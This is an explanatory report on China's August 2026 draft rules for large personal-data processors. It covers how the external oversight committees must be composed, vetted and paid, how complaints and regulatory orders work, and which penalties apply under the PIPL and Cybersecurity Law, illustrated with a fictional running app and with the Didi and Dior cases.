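Expanding the committee from seven to nine members gives a company one more internal seat, but expanding it from nine to eleven adds none, because both new members must be external. A committee of seven costs the least, while a committee of nine suits a company that wants as much influence as possible, since its three insiders need to persuade only two of the six outsiders to form a majority.

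Neither the law firm nor the adviser reports a formula linking committee size to the number of users. Without one, companies with 12 million and 500 million users could both choose seven members, and the regulator would have to argue that the larger company's committee is too small.

An odd number prevents ties only while every seat is full and everyone votes. If one person resigns from a committee of seven, the remaining six are below the minimum and can tie three to three. If an external member leaves a committee of nine with six external members, five of the remaining eight are external, which is less than two-thirds. A company would therefore be wise to have a vetted replacement ready.

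The CAC could handle vacancies on oversight committees the way China's rules for listed companies handle the resignation of independent directors. If a resignation leaves a company with too few independent directors, the company has 60 days to find a successor, and the departing director stays until then.

### Who counts as external

Under the August 2026 draft, China Briefing expects companies to vet, appoint and pay the committee members themselves. The CAC receives the members' details, which Reed Smith describes as a filing, not a request for approval. Caixin's *External Supervision Looms Over China's Big Tech* (2025), an opinion article on the committee draft, describes the policy as "embedding independent supervisors inside the companies", which might suggest instead that the state sends them.

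According to China Briefing, external members must meet "certain conditions" and stay independent, meaning they have no affiliation with the company. An employee is plainly affiliated, but a supplier's engineer or a professor who advises the company twice a year is harder to classify.

The closest Chinese guide is the securities regulator's 2023 rules on independent directors of listed companies. They don't apply to oversight committees, but they show how a Chinese regulator defines independence in detail. Among others, they exclude:

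- people who work for the company or its subsidiaries, and their close relatives
- people who own 1% or more of its shares
- people who have major business dealings with the company, or who work for an organisation that does
- people who provide it with financial, legal or consulting services
- anyone who was in one of these positions in the past 12 months.

This list concerns money and employment, so it would miss some ties that matter for personal data. For example, a researcher might build her career on free access to a company's user records. She may have no significant contract with the company and own no shares in it, but she would lose her research material if it cut her off. The CAC could cover such cases by treating access to the company's data as an affiliation.

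Clifford Chance reports that the committee draft required members to be independent when appointed and throughout their tenure, and China Briefing describes a similar continuing duty in the new text. A professor who joins the committee in 2027 and accepts a consulting contract from the company in 2028 would no longer qualify. The company could catch this by comparing its list of members with its payment records every year, and an inspector could make the same comparison.

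### The security background check

China Briefing also reports that companies must carry out a security background check on every external member. Article 30 of the Network Data Regulations already requires some holders of important data to vet their head of network data security and staff in key posts, and lets them ask the police and state security authorities for help. Committee members may learn about weaknesses in a company's systems, which is probably why the CAC wants companies to vet them too.

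Because a company vets the people who will supervise it, it can use the check to reject a critic. If it could fail a candidate without giving reasons, outsiders would not know whether the cause was a conviction for selling data or a newspaper column criticizing the company. Written reasons that the CAC could inspect would make it harder to reject candidates for their criticism.

A background check also involves personal data, some of it possibly sensitive, so the PIPL's usual duties on notice, necessity and deletion apply to the candidates' files, including those of people the company rejects.

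### Terms, several seats and removal

The committee draft covered the qualifications, term lengths and dismissal of external members, according to MLex's *China drafts rules for personal-data oversight committees for large platforms* (2025). Neither Reed Smith nor China Briefing mentions terms or dismissal in its summary of the August 2026 draft. Both summaries cover the whole draft in a few pages, so companies can't tell from them whether the CAC kept these rules.

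The length of a term affects how freely members can speak. A member whose one-year term ends in December may hesitate to criticise the company in November if the company decides whether to renew it. A longer term reduces that pressure, but members who stay for many years may grow close to management. The securities regulator limited independent directors to six consecutive years at one company.

A limit on how many committees one person can join would have to take account of how many experts China has. If the CAC designated 100 companies and each chose the smallest committee, they would have 500 external seats to fill. That would take 500 people at one seat each, or 167 if each person could hold three, the general limit for independent directors. But people with three seats would have less time for each company, and someone who served two rival delivery apps would learn the plans of both.

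A corporate group with three designated subsidiaries would apparently need three committees, with at least 15 external seats in total. It might want to appoint the same five people to all three, but if one subsidiary pays a member, a strict regulator could treat that person as affiliated with the other two.

Dismissal matters most when a member has just objected to something. A listed company that removes an independent director early must publish its reasons and any objection from the director. An oversight committee could include the same requirement in its operating rules. Without such a rule, the clearest warning sign would be several members leaving the same committee early. The CAC could see this if companies had to report each change of membership.

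### Seven candidates for Morning Mile

Suppose the CAC adopts the draft unchanged and designates Morning Mile, the fictional running app, on 1 March 2027. The company must set up its committee by 1 September. It chooses the minimum size, which requires five external members, and its chief executive proposes seven candidates for those seats. The decisions below apply the ban on affiliation that China Briefing reports, using the rules for independent directors as a guide to interpreting it.

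| Candidate | External seat? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Professor Han, who teaches data protection law and has no dealings with the company | Yes | She is independent and knows the subject |
| Mr Qiu, who left the company's product team in November 2026 | No | He left less than 12 months ago and would be reviewing his own work |
| Ms Deng, an engineer at Pathkit Maps, which makes the app's map software | No | Her employer supplies the company and collects its runners' locations |
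| Ms Luo, who works for a consumer association and has criticised the app in public | Yes | Criticism is not an affiliation |
| Dr Shen, a security researcher whose laboratory gets a third of its budget from the company | No | His laboratory depends on the company's money |
| Mr Tang, who retired in January 2026 as head of the provincial CAC division that supervised apps | No | He is independent of the company, but another law probably bars him |
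| Ms Zhou, the company's protection officer | No | She is an employee |

Only Han and Luo qualify, assuming that they pass the background check, so Morning Mile must find three more people.

A company must also check candidates against laws outside the draft, as Tang's case shows. Under China's Civil Servants Law, officials of his rank must wait three years after retiring before taking a post at a business directly connected with their former work. Tang's knowledge of the regulator would be useful, but he could not take the post until January 2029.

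Whether Deng and Shen can serve depends on how broadly the CAC defines affiliation. Neither works for Morning Mile, so both could serve under a narrow definition. That would defeat much of the rule's purpose, because Deng would have to judge whether her own employer collects too much data, and Shen, whose laboratory gets a third of its budget from Morning Mile, could lose that funding over a critical opinion. He would be a reasonable choice if the company provided only 1% of the budget.

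Qiu could pass the 12-month test in November 2027, after the deadline. Even then, he would be a poor choice while the app still uses features he designed.

The heads of engineering and customer service would be better choices for the two internal seats than Zhou, though she could in principle take one. According to China Briefing, the committee supervises the protection officer's work, so Zhou would be supervising herself. She could instead attend meetings to give her reports, without a vote.

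If Morning Mile ignored these problems and appointed the first five people on the list, only two of the five would actually be external. An inspector might notice this without access to company files, because Article 10 requires the app's privacy notice to name the operator of each software kit, so Deng's employer would be publicly listed there.

### Pay, operating rules and filing

The company sets a standard for external members' allowances, and its board or another decision-making body must approve it, according to China Briefing. Letting another body approve the standard is useful because some large processors, such as hospitals, may not have a board. A common standard also makes it harder to pay a friendly member more than a critical one. At 100,000 yuan a year each, Morning Mile's five external members would cost it 500,000 yuan a year. China Briefing notes that companies must pay the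 allowances every year, on top of what they already spend on compliance staff.

At listed companies, the board proposes independent directors' pay, the shareholders vote on it, and the company publishes it in its annual report. If only the board approves the committee members' pay, the decision rests with the people whose choices the committee may criticise, which raises a question about its independence.

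According to China Briefing, the committee must draw up its own operating rules based on requirements that the CAC attached to the draft. It therefore has to hold its first meeting before it has any rules for meetings. The simplest solution is to adopt the CAC's requirements unchanged at that meeting and add details later, such as how many members must attend and who may call an extra session.

Reed Smith reports that the company must file the operating rules and the members' details with the CAC. Morning Mile must also make a filing on its protection officer and data centre by 13 April 2027, but it can't combine the two filings unless it forms its committee unusually early.

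Six months is enough if the company starts at once, but many steps depend on one another. Morning Mile can't offer candidates a definite allowance until its board approves the standard, and it shouldn't appoint anyone before the background check is complete. If it began looking for members in July, one failed check could make it miss the September deadline.

### Changes since the committee draft

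The table compares Clifford Chance's and MLex's descriptions of the committee draft with Reed Smith's and China Briefing's descriptions of the August 2026 draft. "Not mentioned" means that these summaries don't mention a rule, though the draft may still contain it.

| Point | Committee draft, September 2025 | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | Seven, and more for larger platforms | Seven, and more for larger companies |
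| Odd number | Not mentioned | Required |
| External members | At least two-thirds | At least two-thirds |
| Chair | Not mentioned | An external member |
| Deadline | Not mentioned | Six months from designation |
| Independence | Checked on appointment and required throughout tenure | No affiliation with the company |
| Security background check | Not mentioned | Required for all external members |
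| Terms and dismissal | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Allowances | Not mentioned | Company sets a standard, and its board or a similar body approves it |
| Author of the operating rules | The platform | The committee, based on the CAC's requirements |
| Public comment on the rules | At least 15 days | Not mentioned |
| Publication | The rules and information on members | Not mentioned |
| Filing | The rules, with the local CAC | The rules and members' details, with the CAC |
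| Yearly report | To the local CAC | In the first quarter, through the provincial CAC |

The CAC kept the committee's basic size and make-up. The clearest change is who writes the operating rules. Under the committee draft, the platform wrote them and could have made it difficult for its own supervisors to call a meeting. If China Briefing's account is accurate, the committee now writes them itself and can cite the CAC's text if management objects.

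In exchange, the public may have lost the committee draft's provisions giving users at least 15 days to comment on the rules and letting them see who the members were. Seeing the names would have allowed a journalist or former colleague to recognise Deng as a supplier's engineer. If companies only have to file the names with the CAC, its officials must find such ties themselves for every committee in the country. The CAC could solve this by requiring each company to publish its committee members' names, main jobs and any payments they have received from the company in the past year.

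## What the oversight committee does and how independent it can be

The oversight committee supervises how the company handles personal data, while managers still make the decisions. China Briefing lists eleven matters within the committee's remit. The table gives examples of what a committee could do about each matter, but the August 2026 draft does not require these actions.

| Area | Matter | Example of supervision |
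|---|---|---|
| Rules | Compliance system for personal information | Pick one internal policy and check whether staff follow it |
| Rules | Writing and major revision of platform rules and processing rules | Compare a new privacy notice with what the app collects |
| Risky data and uses | Sensitive data and minors' data | Test whether a 12-year-old can sign up without a parent |
| Risky data and uses | Exports | Compare the data sent abroad with the approval or contract for it |
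| Risky data and uses | Automated decisions | Turn off recommendations on a test account and see whether they stop |
| Checks and incidents | Impact assessments, compliance audits and risk assessments | Check that each assessment came before the launch |
| Checks and incidents | Security incidents | Trace one leak from its discovery to the report to regulators |
| People | Individuals' requests, complaints and reports | Read a sample of refused deletion requests |
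| People | Work of the protection officer and other responsible staff | Ask which of the officer's objections management rejected, and why |
| Publication | Social responsibility report | Compare the report with the committee's own minutes |
| Other | Anything else that laws, regulations or departmental rules require | Depends on the rule |

This is a lot of work for part-time outsiders. A committee that met for one eight-hour day each quarter would have about three hours a year for each matter. It would do better to concentrate on sensitive data and new uses of data, where mistakes do the most harm, and to rely on outside audits for much of the rest.

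The committee supervises only major revisions of the company's rules, so a company could avoid scrutiny by splitting one large change into several small ones, for example by adding one advertising partner a month. A list of all changes would let the committee see the pattern.

The protection officer's place on the list is awkward, because Article 26 of the draft also makes the officer the committee's regular source of information. An officer who has overlooked a leak won't report it. Customer complaints and outside audits would let the committee check what the officer tells it.

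According to Clifford Chance, the September 2025 committee draft would have the committee supervise whether the company makes the corrections regulators order, but China Briefing doesn't list this task. Without it, the committee could still check corrections when it examines the compliance system, but the company could more easily argue that they are a matter between itself and the regulator.

### Meetings, documents and opinions

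Under the committee draft, a committee would meet regularly and keep channels open for users to raise concerns about their data, according to CADE Project's *China proposes independent oversight committees to strengthen data protection* (2025). Clifford Chance reports that the committee could issue opinions and urge the company to carry them out within ten days. If the committee was not satisfied with the response, it could report the matter to the local CAC office.

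China Briefing's and Reed Smith's summaries of the August 2026 draft don't mention the ten-day period, a minimum number of meetings or a right to see documents. Caixin's Chinese edition reports that the draft devotes a chapter to the committee. Companies may find such rules there or in the CAC's attached requirements.

Absences can make it easier for insiders to win a vote. On a committee of seven with two insiders, the insiders need two outside votes for a majority when everyone attends. If only five members attend and a majority of those present is enough, they need just one. The operating rules could prevent this by requiring four votes regardless of attendance.

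Access to documents matters even more, because members can't object to a plan they have never heard of. Article 26 requires the protection officer to report to the committee "regularly" but sets no interval. Because companies may delete staff access records after six months, a committee that met once a year could find half the year's records gone. Quarterly meetings would avoid this problem if members could ask for the records themselves and question the staff who made them.

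The company will reasonably want committee members to keep its secrets, since they may see unreleased products and security flaws. But a broad confidentiality agreement could stop them from telling the regulator about a violation. The operating rules should therefore state that confidentiality does not cover reports to the authorities.

Contact with users would give the committee information that management has not selected. CADE Project describes the channels for this contact as the committee's own task. China Briefing instead lists supervising how the company handles requests and complaints. A committee with only that task would learn about users mainly from company files, and might never see a complaint that customer service had wrongly closed. Even a separate email address would let users reach the committee directly.

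Clifford Chance and CADE Project differ slightly on how the company had to respond to an opinion under the committee draft. Clifford Chance says the regulator receives a report if the company fails to address the opinion to the committee's satisfaction. In CADE Project's account, the matter can go to the provincial regulator if the company does not act and also gives unsatisfactory reasons, so the company may decline to follow an opinion if it explains itself well. This is the more workable rule, because a company can write a reasoned answer in ten days, but rebuilding an advertising system can take months.

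### An objection to advertising by location

Suppose the CAC has adopted the draft unchanged, and the committee at Morning Mile, the invented running app, has kept the ten-day period in its operating rules. The committee has five external and two internal members. The marketing department wants to show runners advertisements for shops along their usual routes, starting on 1 March 2028. Morning Mile would match runners to shops itself, so no shop would receive the runners' data.

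The protection officer, Ms Zhou, mentions the plan in her regular report, and the committee discusses it on 10 January. The two insiders defend the plan and persuade one outsider, but the other four outsiders vote for an opinion with three demands:

- Morning Mile must ask runners to agree to the new purpose, because they let the app record their location only to draw routes and measure distance.
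- The consent must be separate, because routes reveal a person's movements and are therefore sensitive.
- Even for runners who agree, the company should ignore stops at clinics and places of worship.

The two demands about consent restate Articles 11 and 12 of the draft, which bind Morning Mile whether or not the committee objects. The company would also need an impact assessment and, under Article 17, an option to turn off personalised marketing.

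The demand about clinics is closer to advice. Article 11 requires a company that relies on consent to handle data in the way that least affects people's rights, which gives the committee a legal argument. Morning Mile could answer that runners accepted the effect on their rights when they read a clear request and agreed to it, and a regulator might side with either.

| Date | Step | Consequence |
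|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2028 | The committee sends its opinion | The plan can continue |
| 20 January 2028 | The ten days end | Morning Mile should have acted or given its reasons |
| 21 January 2028 | The committee can report to the CAC's local office | The regulator may hear of the plan for the first time |
| 1 March 2028 | Planned launch | The opinion alone does not stop it |
| 31 March 2028 | Last day for the report on the committee's work in 2027 | The objection falls outside the period |
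| 31 March 2029 | Last day for the report on 2028 | The regulator should learn of the objection, if nobody has reported it before |

If Morning Mile accepts all three demands, the regulator does not need to hear about the dispute until the yearly report. A partial concession is harder to handle. If the company agrees to ask for separate consent but keeps the clinics because health advertisements earn the most, the committee must decide whether the remaining disagreement is worth reporting. If it reported every disagreement, managers would soon tell it as little as possible.

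If Morning Mile refuses to ask for consent, the committee should report the refusal to the CAC on 21 January, leaving the regulator almost six weeks to act before the launch. Neither Clifford Chance nor CADE Project describes a committee power to suspend a product, so only the regulator could stop the launch against the company's will. Zhou could also go to the provincial CAC herself, even if the committee had voted the other way.

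The opinion still weakens Morning Mile's position if regulators later find that it used the routes unlawfully. The company can hardly claim that nobody had noticed the problem, since four outsiders explained it in writing seven weeks before the launch.

### The report in the first quarter

In the first quarter of each year, the company must submit a report through the provincial CAC on the committee's work in the previous year. This is a slow way to warn regulators, because an objection from early January can take almost 15 months to appear in a report. By then, a campaign may have ended and the company may have deleted the access records.

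The report is more useful for comparing companies. If 50 committees each issued several opinions and the committee of a very large processor issued none, the CAC would have a reason to ask why. The company might have handled data unusually well, or its committee might have seen very little.

According to China Briefing, the company submits this report, even though it is about the committee that supervises the company. Managers could describe the location dispute as "a constructive discussion of new features". To guard against this, the committee could approve the text before the company submits it and attach a list of its opinions, the votes and the company's answers.

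The public would learn less about the supervisory body's work than the regulator would. A large platform must also describe that work in its public social responsibility report, but it could satisfy this duty with one sentence on how often the members met.

### Committees that already exist

In October 2021, before the PIPL's requirement to have an outside supervisory body took effect, Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, announced an external committee to supervise its protection of personal information. It publicly invited people to apply for membership. An open call is a better start than a private list of candidates because the company's critics can at least apply.

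However, an announcement is weak evidence that a committee had influence. Showing that a committee changed something would require a committee opinion dated before the change and the company's response to it. The PIPL did not require companies to publish either, and few companies voluntarily publish criticism of themselves. Outsiders therefore have little evidence for judging whether the early committees changed any products.

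The lack of detailed rules also makes these committees a poor test of the August 2026 draft. Few visible results since 2021 could mean that outside supervision doesn't work, or only that it doesn't work when committees have no deadlines and no duty to report to the regulator.

### Independence from the company

Reed Smith describes the committee as an "independent oversight layer" that builds outside accountability into how companies manage data. The voting rules support this view because insiders can't carry a decision alone, and an external chair can put an unwelcome subject on the agenda. China Briefing puts more weight on the committee's direct line to the CAC, which it expects to replace a more "self-directed" form of compliance. It sees the committee as a way to catch problems that periodic audits and post-incident penalties would address too late.

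The company selects, vets and pays the people who supervise it, which gives management influence over them. The ban on affiliations and the common standard for allowances reduce that influence, but the company can still choose people who are unlikely to challenge it, and the board can still cut everyone's allowance after a difficult year.

A stronger safeguard would prevent management from controlling the money. Meta, for example, uses a separate trust to fund its Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Large processors could pay several years' allowances into a similar fund when they appoint the committee.

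A lack of time and information is a more serious weakness, and Chinese company law offers a discouraging precedent. Chinese companies traditionally had a supervisory board, separate from the board of directors, that was supposed to oversee directors and executives. The 2023 revision of the Company Law lets companies replace it with an audit committee of directors, and *保险公司取消监事会后的公司治理研究*, a Mondaq article on corporate governance at insurers, reports that five listed insurers have done so since 2025.

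The Mondaq article gives four reasons why supervision by these boards had become hollow:

- Many members lacked the necessary expertise, and most were insiders or came from shareholders.
- The boards had few staff of their own and met only a few times a year.
- They depended on reports and on sitting in at directors' meetings, so they learned of decisions late.
- Members earned about the same whether or not they did the work well.

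These boards failed even though they had the legal power to inspect a company's accounts, investigate irregularities, propose that shareholders dismiss a director, and in some cases sue directors. An oversight committee that can only issue opinions and report to the regulator would have less power. The remedy for insurers is also the opposite of the draft's approach, because audit committee members are themselves directors and take part in the decisions they supervise.

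The draft addresses part of this criticism. Two-thirds of an oversight committee's members come from outside, and CADE Project reports that the committee draft required them to have at least three years' experience in data security. The protection officer takes part in decisions about personal data and reports to the committee, so the committee hears from someone involved in those decisions. The committee also has a narrower remit than a supervisory board, which had to follow a company's whole business.

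Staff and incentives remain a problem. Seven people who meet four times a year can't test an app after every update. They would need a small secretariat and a budget for outside technicians, but Article 26 provides for "necessary support" only for the protection officer. A fixed allowance also pays a member who reads 200 complaints the same as one who reads none. Publishing attendance and each member's votes would at least make the difference in effort visible.

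### Independence from the regulator

The CAC can influence the committee in several ways. It writes the template for the operating rules, receives the members' names and the yearly report, and, according to Reed Smith, can have a committee dissolved if it fails to function. Caixin's opinion article on the committee draft presents the committees as another step by Beijing to bring its technology giants under control, and Caixin Global's report on the August 2026 draft also describes tighter "official scrutiny".

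These powers strengthen the committee's position with the company, because Morning Mile would find it harder to ignore four outsiders if the regulator might read their opinion. The company chooses the members, which makes them less independent of management but also limits the state's influence.

The two kinds of independence matter in different cases. In the dispute over location data, runners and the CAC want much the same thing, so a committee that favours the CAC would still serve runners well. It would be less useful to a runner who feared that the police had obtained her routes without good reason. None of the ten matters China Briefing names covers requests by the authorities for data, and a committee that depends on a government regulator has little reason to raise the subject.

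### The missing data protection authority

A committee's report goes to the CAC because China has no authority that deals only with data protection. Yuan Shangxun (2025) contrasts this with China's neighbours in *中国における個人情報保護の監督体制に関する一考察*, a study published at Keio University. South Korea created a data protection commission under a 2011 law, Japan followed in 2016, and Taiwan changed its law in 2023 after its constitutional court ordered an independent supervisor. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires an independent authority.

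Chinese scholars call their country's supervisory arrangement the "1+X model", in which the "1" is the CAC and the "X" is the other supervising departments, including the police and the central bank. The CAC began in 2011 as an office of the State Council. In 2018 the authorities merged it with the Communist Party's cyberspace office and placed it directly under the Party's Central Committee.

Yuan groups the scholars' criticisms under four headings:

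- **No independent check on the regulators.** Many of them hold huge amounts of personal data themselves. The police run camera networks with face recognition, and officers have been caught selling citizens' data.
- **Competing priorities.** The CAC's core work is network security and digital development, so data protection may have to wait.
- **Different standards.** Cui Mengxue, one of the scholars Yuan cites, counted about 20 national laws with clear provisions on personal information, more than 50 departmental rules and 400 local regulations.
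- **Gaps and overlaps.** Two departments may punish the same conduct, or each may leave it to the other.

Japan's experience suggests the worry about gaps is realistic. Before Japan had a single authority, different ministers supervised different industries. In 2014 a contractor's employee sold about 29 million customer records from the education company Benesse, and the government took more than two months to decide which minister was responsible for the case.

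The proposed remedies differ in how much they would separate supervision from existing departments. In 2006 Zhou Hanhua, who drafted a model law at the request of a State Council office, suggested independent information commissions within the state that would include outside experts and make binding decisions on appeals against government departments. Under the August 2026 draft, outsiders would instead give opinions inside companies.

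Zhang Xinbao and Ge Xin proposed a smaller change in 2019. They wanted the law to let the CAC guide other departments as well as coordinate them, with a data protection committee inside the CAC to bring the ministries together. They thought this would perform some of the functions of a foreign data protection authority and make it harder for departments to pass responsibility to one another. The PIPL made the CAC responsible for coordinating other departments but did not give it the authority to guide them.

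Since the PIPL took effect, Zhang Tao has argued for a national commission modelled on Japan's, with legal requirements for who may lead and staff it. Ni Zhao focuses on data held by the state and wants independent supervisors inside and outside each government body. The outside supervisor would control its own staff and budget and could also examine regulators that neglect their duties.

With a separate authority, the committee's report of 21 January in the Morning Mile case would go to an office whose main job was data protection, and that office might be able to decide in the six weeks before the launch. But a separate authority would not give the committee more time or better access to documents, or change who pays it.

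Article 4 of the August 2026 draft keeps the existing division of work and requires the CAC, the telecommunications regulator and the police to share information about large processors and cooperate more closely. That could reduce duplicate investigations, but it does not address the scholars' complaint that the departments supervising others' data have no independent supervisor.

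## Complaints, inspections and penalties

A user who thinks a large processor has mishandled her data would normally complain to the company first. According to Reed Smith, the August 2026 draft requires the company to provide complaint channels that people can easily use and to disclose them in its privacy notice. The company must accept and resolve each complaint within a set time of no more than 15 working days.

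The Network Data Regulations already require a convenient complaint channel and prompt handling, but they set no deadline. Apps already have one under criteria for identifying unlawful data collection, which the CAC and three other authorities published in 2019. The criteria include failure to handle a complaint within 15 working days. The draft would make this deadline a general duty for large processors, so it would also cover complaints about, for example, an insurer's call centre.

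The platform draft instead applied the same limit to regulators. Its Article 20, in Geopolitechs' translation, gave the authorities 15 working days to deal with a complaint about a platform or data centre and tell the complainant the outcome. Reed Smith mentions no deadline for regulators in the new draft. Without one, users would have to rely on Article 65 of the PIPL, which only requires the authorities to handle complaints promptly and report the result.

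The time limit for companies to resolve complaints is hard to square with the draft's other deadlines. A company has 30 working days to transfer a user's data, so it could have to resolve a complaint about a slow transfer before the transfer is due. It could presumably do so by explaining that it still has time.

### Where a user can turn next

Suppose the CAC has adopted the draft unchanged, and Morning Mile, the invented running app, has missed the 2 July 2027 deadline for answering Ms Lin's request to delete an old route. She complains on Monday 5 July. Morning Mile then has until Monday 26 July to resolve the complaint.

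If the company still does nothing, Lin can report it to the CAC's local office. This costs her nothing, and officials can examine records that she can't see. However, a regulator's order wouldn't compensate her for any loss.

If a company refuses Lin's request, she can also sue under Article 50 of the PIPL, which requires the company to give its reasons (English text in Prighter's *Chapter IV*). The article refers to a refusal, so a company that never answers could argue that it hasn't refused anything. A fixed deadline weakens that argument, because Lin can point to the day the company's silence became a breach.

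Article 70 of the PIPL allows prosecutors, certain consumer organisations and bodies chosen by the CAC to sue when a violation harms many people. Few people would sue over one running route, but a lawsuit under Article 70 over a fault in Morning Mile's deletion system could help every runner whose old routes are still on its servers.

A company could appear to meet the deadline by marking complaints as "resolved" without reading them. An inspector could detect this by taking 50 closed complaints about deletion and checking whether the company still has the data.

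### What the regulators can order

The CAC shares supervision with the telecommunications regulator and the police, so a company could deal with the CAC about consent, the telecommunications regulator about its app and the police about a hacked server. The same division applies in the provinces and cities.

Reed Smith lists five measures that these authorities could take. The PIPL already provides for most of them.

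| Measure | Existing power | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | PIPL, Article 63 | Officials question staff, copy records and examine equipment |
| Interview | PIPL, Article 64 | Officials summon the company's legal representative or chief manager to discuss a serious risk or an incident |
| Order to correct | PIPL, Article 66 | The company must end the violation |
| Order to dissolve the oversight committee | No specific power | Applies if the committee fails to function as required |
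| Order to use an outside data centre | No specific power | Applies if the company fails to correct its faults |

The company must have a committee, so an order to dissolve it makes sense only if the company must then form a new one, though Reed Smith says only "dissolve". A deadline for the replacement in the final text would help, since the six months given to a newly designated company would be a long time to go without supervision.

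The order could also penalize the wrong people. If managers withheld documents from the committee, its members might have issued no opinions because they lacked information. Dissolving the committee would then remove the outsiders and leave the managers in place. A regulator should first find out what the members asked for and what they received.

An order to use an outside data centre would require a company to entrust its processing to an operator that meets the draft's conditions on location, nationality and standards. This could help if the company keeps leaving its own servers unprotected, but it would not help runners whose routes Morning Mile uses without consent, because Morning Mile could give the new operator the same unlawful instructions.

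The legal basis for this order is also uncertain. The CAC could treat it as a form of the "order to correct" in Article 66 of the PIPL. A company could reply that correcting a fault means ending it, and that the law doesn't let a regulator choose a company's supplier. The regulator's argument would be strongest if the company had already tried and failed to fix its own data centre.

### When a leak leads to a compulsory audit

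The platform draft contained figures for the size of a leak that would justify intervention. Under its Article 17, the authorities could order an outside audit or risk assessment if:

- the platform's handling of data seriously affected people's rights or lacked adequate security
- it had repeatedly sent data abroad unlawfully
- its activities were likely to infringe the rights of many people
- an incident exposed, altered or destroyed the data of more than 1 million people, or the sensitive data of more than 100,000.

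The authorities could also add grounds, and could make a platform use an outside data centre if they judged it unable to keep personal information secure. According to Reed Smith, the August 2026 draft instead allows that order when the company has failed to correct its faults, which would give companies a chance to avoid the move.

Article 17 of the draft provided for compulsory checks and possibly a change of data centre, but not for fines. The subheading of Zhao's *Platforms face stringent new privacy rules* (2025) nevertheless refers to "heavy penalties for repeated or massive data incidents".

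Neither Reed Smith's nor China Briefing's summary of the August 2026 draft includes the two figures. The figures would apply to large processors anyway, because the Audit Measures already use them. The Audit Measures don't list repeated unlawful exports as a separate ground, so a regulator would have to show that the exports created a serious risk or threatened many people's rights.

The thresholds are the same for companies of every size. One million people are a tenth of the customers of a company that has just reached the size criterion, but only 0.2% of the customers of a company with 500 million. A company could also have four leaks in a year, each affecting 900,000 people, without reaching the one-million threshold. The regulator would then have to argue that the series of leaks showed a serious lack of security.

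A company that receives an audit order must pay for the audit, give the auditor access and finish by the regulator's deadline. It must then correct the faults and report on the corrections within 15 working days of completing them.

### Why the fines come from other laws

Reed Smith reports that the draft relies on existing laws and regulations for penalties, including the PIPL and the Network Data Regulations, with criminal liability for the worst cases. The CAC has little power to add its own penalties, because under China's Administrative Penalty Law a departmental rule can create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines, and only where no law or State Council regulation covers the matter. In 2021 the State Council capped such fines at 100,000 yuan in most cases, a small amount for a company with 10 million customers.

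Article 66 of the PIPL allows much larger fines.

| | Ordinary violation | Serious violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for the company | Up to 1 million yuan if it refuses to correct the violation | Up to 50 million yuan, or up to 5% of the previous year's turnover |
| Fine for individuals directly responsible | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | 100,000 to 1 million yuan |
| Effect on business | Authorities can suspend or shut down the app | Authorities can suspend the business or have its licence revoked |
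| Ban on individuals | None | For a set period, no post as director, supervisor, senior manager or protection officer |
| Who decides | Any competent authority | An authority at provincial level or above |

In both cases the authorities can also confiscate unlawful income. The fixed ceiling of 50 million yuan equals 5% of turnover for a company with a turnover of 1 billion yuan. Above that turnover, the 5% ceiling is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion yuan, it is 1 billion yuan, or 20 times the fixed ceiling.

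Article 66 doesn't define turnover. Suppose the Chinese subsidiary of Larkfield, the fictional clothing chain, has a turnover of 2 billion yuan and the whole group has 40 billion. The maximum fine would be 100 million yuan if the authorities counted only the subsidiary's turnover and 2 billion if they counted the group's. The case for the larger figure would be stronger if headquarters decided how the subsidiary handles customers' data.

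These penalties apply to violations of the PIPL, so it would be harder to use them to enforce duties that only the draft would impose. A company that shares health data without separate consent plainly violates the PIPL, but one that reports a new data centre operator on the 35th working day instead of the 30th could argue that Article 66 doesn't cover the delay. The CAC would have to connect each new duty to one already in the PIPL, such as the general duty to keep data safe.

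The Cybersecurity Law provides another set of fines, which rose on 1 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed, Maximum Penalty Cap Reaches RMB 10 Million* (2025), companies now face fines of up to 10 million yuan and responsible individuals up to 1 million. Authorities can also fine a company for a first offence, whereas previously they could only warn it.

The maximum fine under the amended Cybersecurity Law applies to especially severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. For a large data leak, the range is 500,000 to 2 million yuan. A large processor therefore still faces larger potential fines under the PIPL, but the Cybersecurity Law is easier to apply to a company that handled data for lawful purposes but protected it badly.

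### Didi, Dior and the lists of apps

In July 2022, the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about 4.6% of its 2021 turnover and close to the 5% ceiling. It also fined Didi's chief executive and president 1 million yuan each, the most that Article 66 allows for an individual.

The CAC found 16 violations, some dating back to 2015. Didi had taken almost 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums and collected excessive face-recognition data on 107 million passengers. The CAC relied on the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law as well as the PIPL, which had been in force for less than nine months.

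The Didi case is a poor guide to the penalty for an ordinary violation. The investigation began as a national security review in July 2021, two days after the company's shares started trading in New York, and the CAC also found security problems that it did not make public. The case does show that the authorities are willing to impose percentage-based fines and punish executives personally.

The penalty on Dior's Shanghai company in 2025 is closer to what a foreign retailer might face. After a leak of customer data in May, the police investigated and found that the company:

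- had sent customers' data to headquarters in France without using any of the three export routes
- had not fully told customers how headquarters would handle their data, or obtained separate consent
- had not protected the data with measures such as encryption and de-identification.

The authorities announced the case in September 2025 without disclosing the amount of any fine, so other companies can't tell how much these faults cost. The case is more useful for showing how violations are discovered. A leak drew the police's attention, but customers would have had trouble discovering two of the three faults, which concerned data exports and consent.

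The telecommunications authorities do much of the routine work on apps. In November 2025 Shanghai's authority named 71 apps and software kits that infringed users' rights, according to JD Supra's *China Monthly Data Protection Update* (2025). Outside testers had found the infringements, and the notice was the authority's tenth of its kind that year. One of the apps belonged to China Eastern, an airline that carries more than 100 million passengers a year. The November 2026 notice, which named 86 apps, followed the same approach.

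Publicly naming an app is quick and can embarrass a well-known company. However, testers mainly see what happens on the phone. They can find a missing entry in a privacy notice, but someone has to inspect an airline's servers to discover that it keeps passengers' passport numbers for too long.

### Police inspections since October 2026

The Ministry of Public Security issued new inspection rules on 6 August 2026, the day before the CAC published its draft. The ministry's rules replaced rules from 2018 and took effect on 1 October, so they already bind companies, unlike the CAC's draft. Cooley (2025) covered the earlier draft of the ministry's rules, which came out a week after the platform draft.

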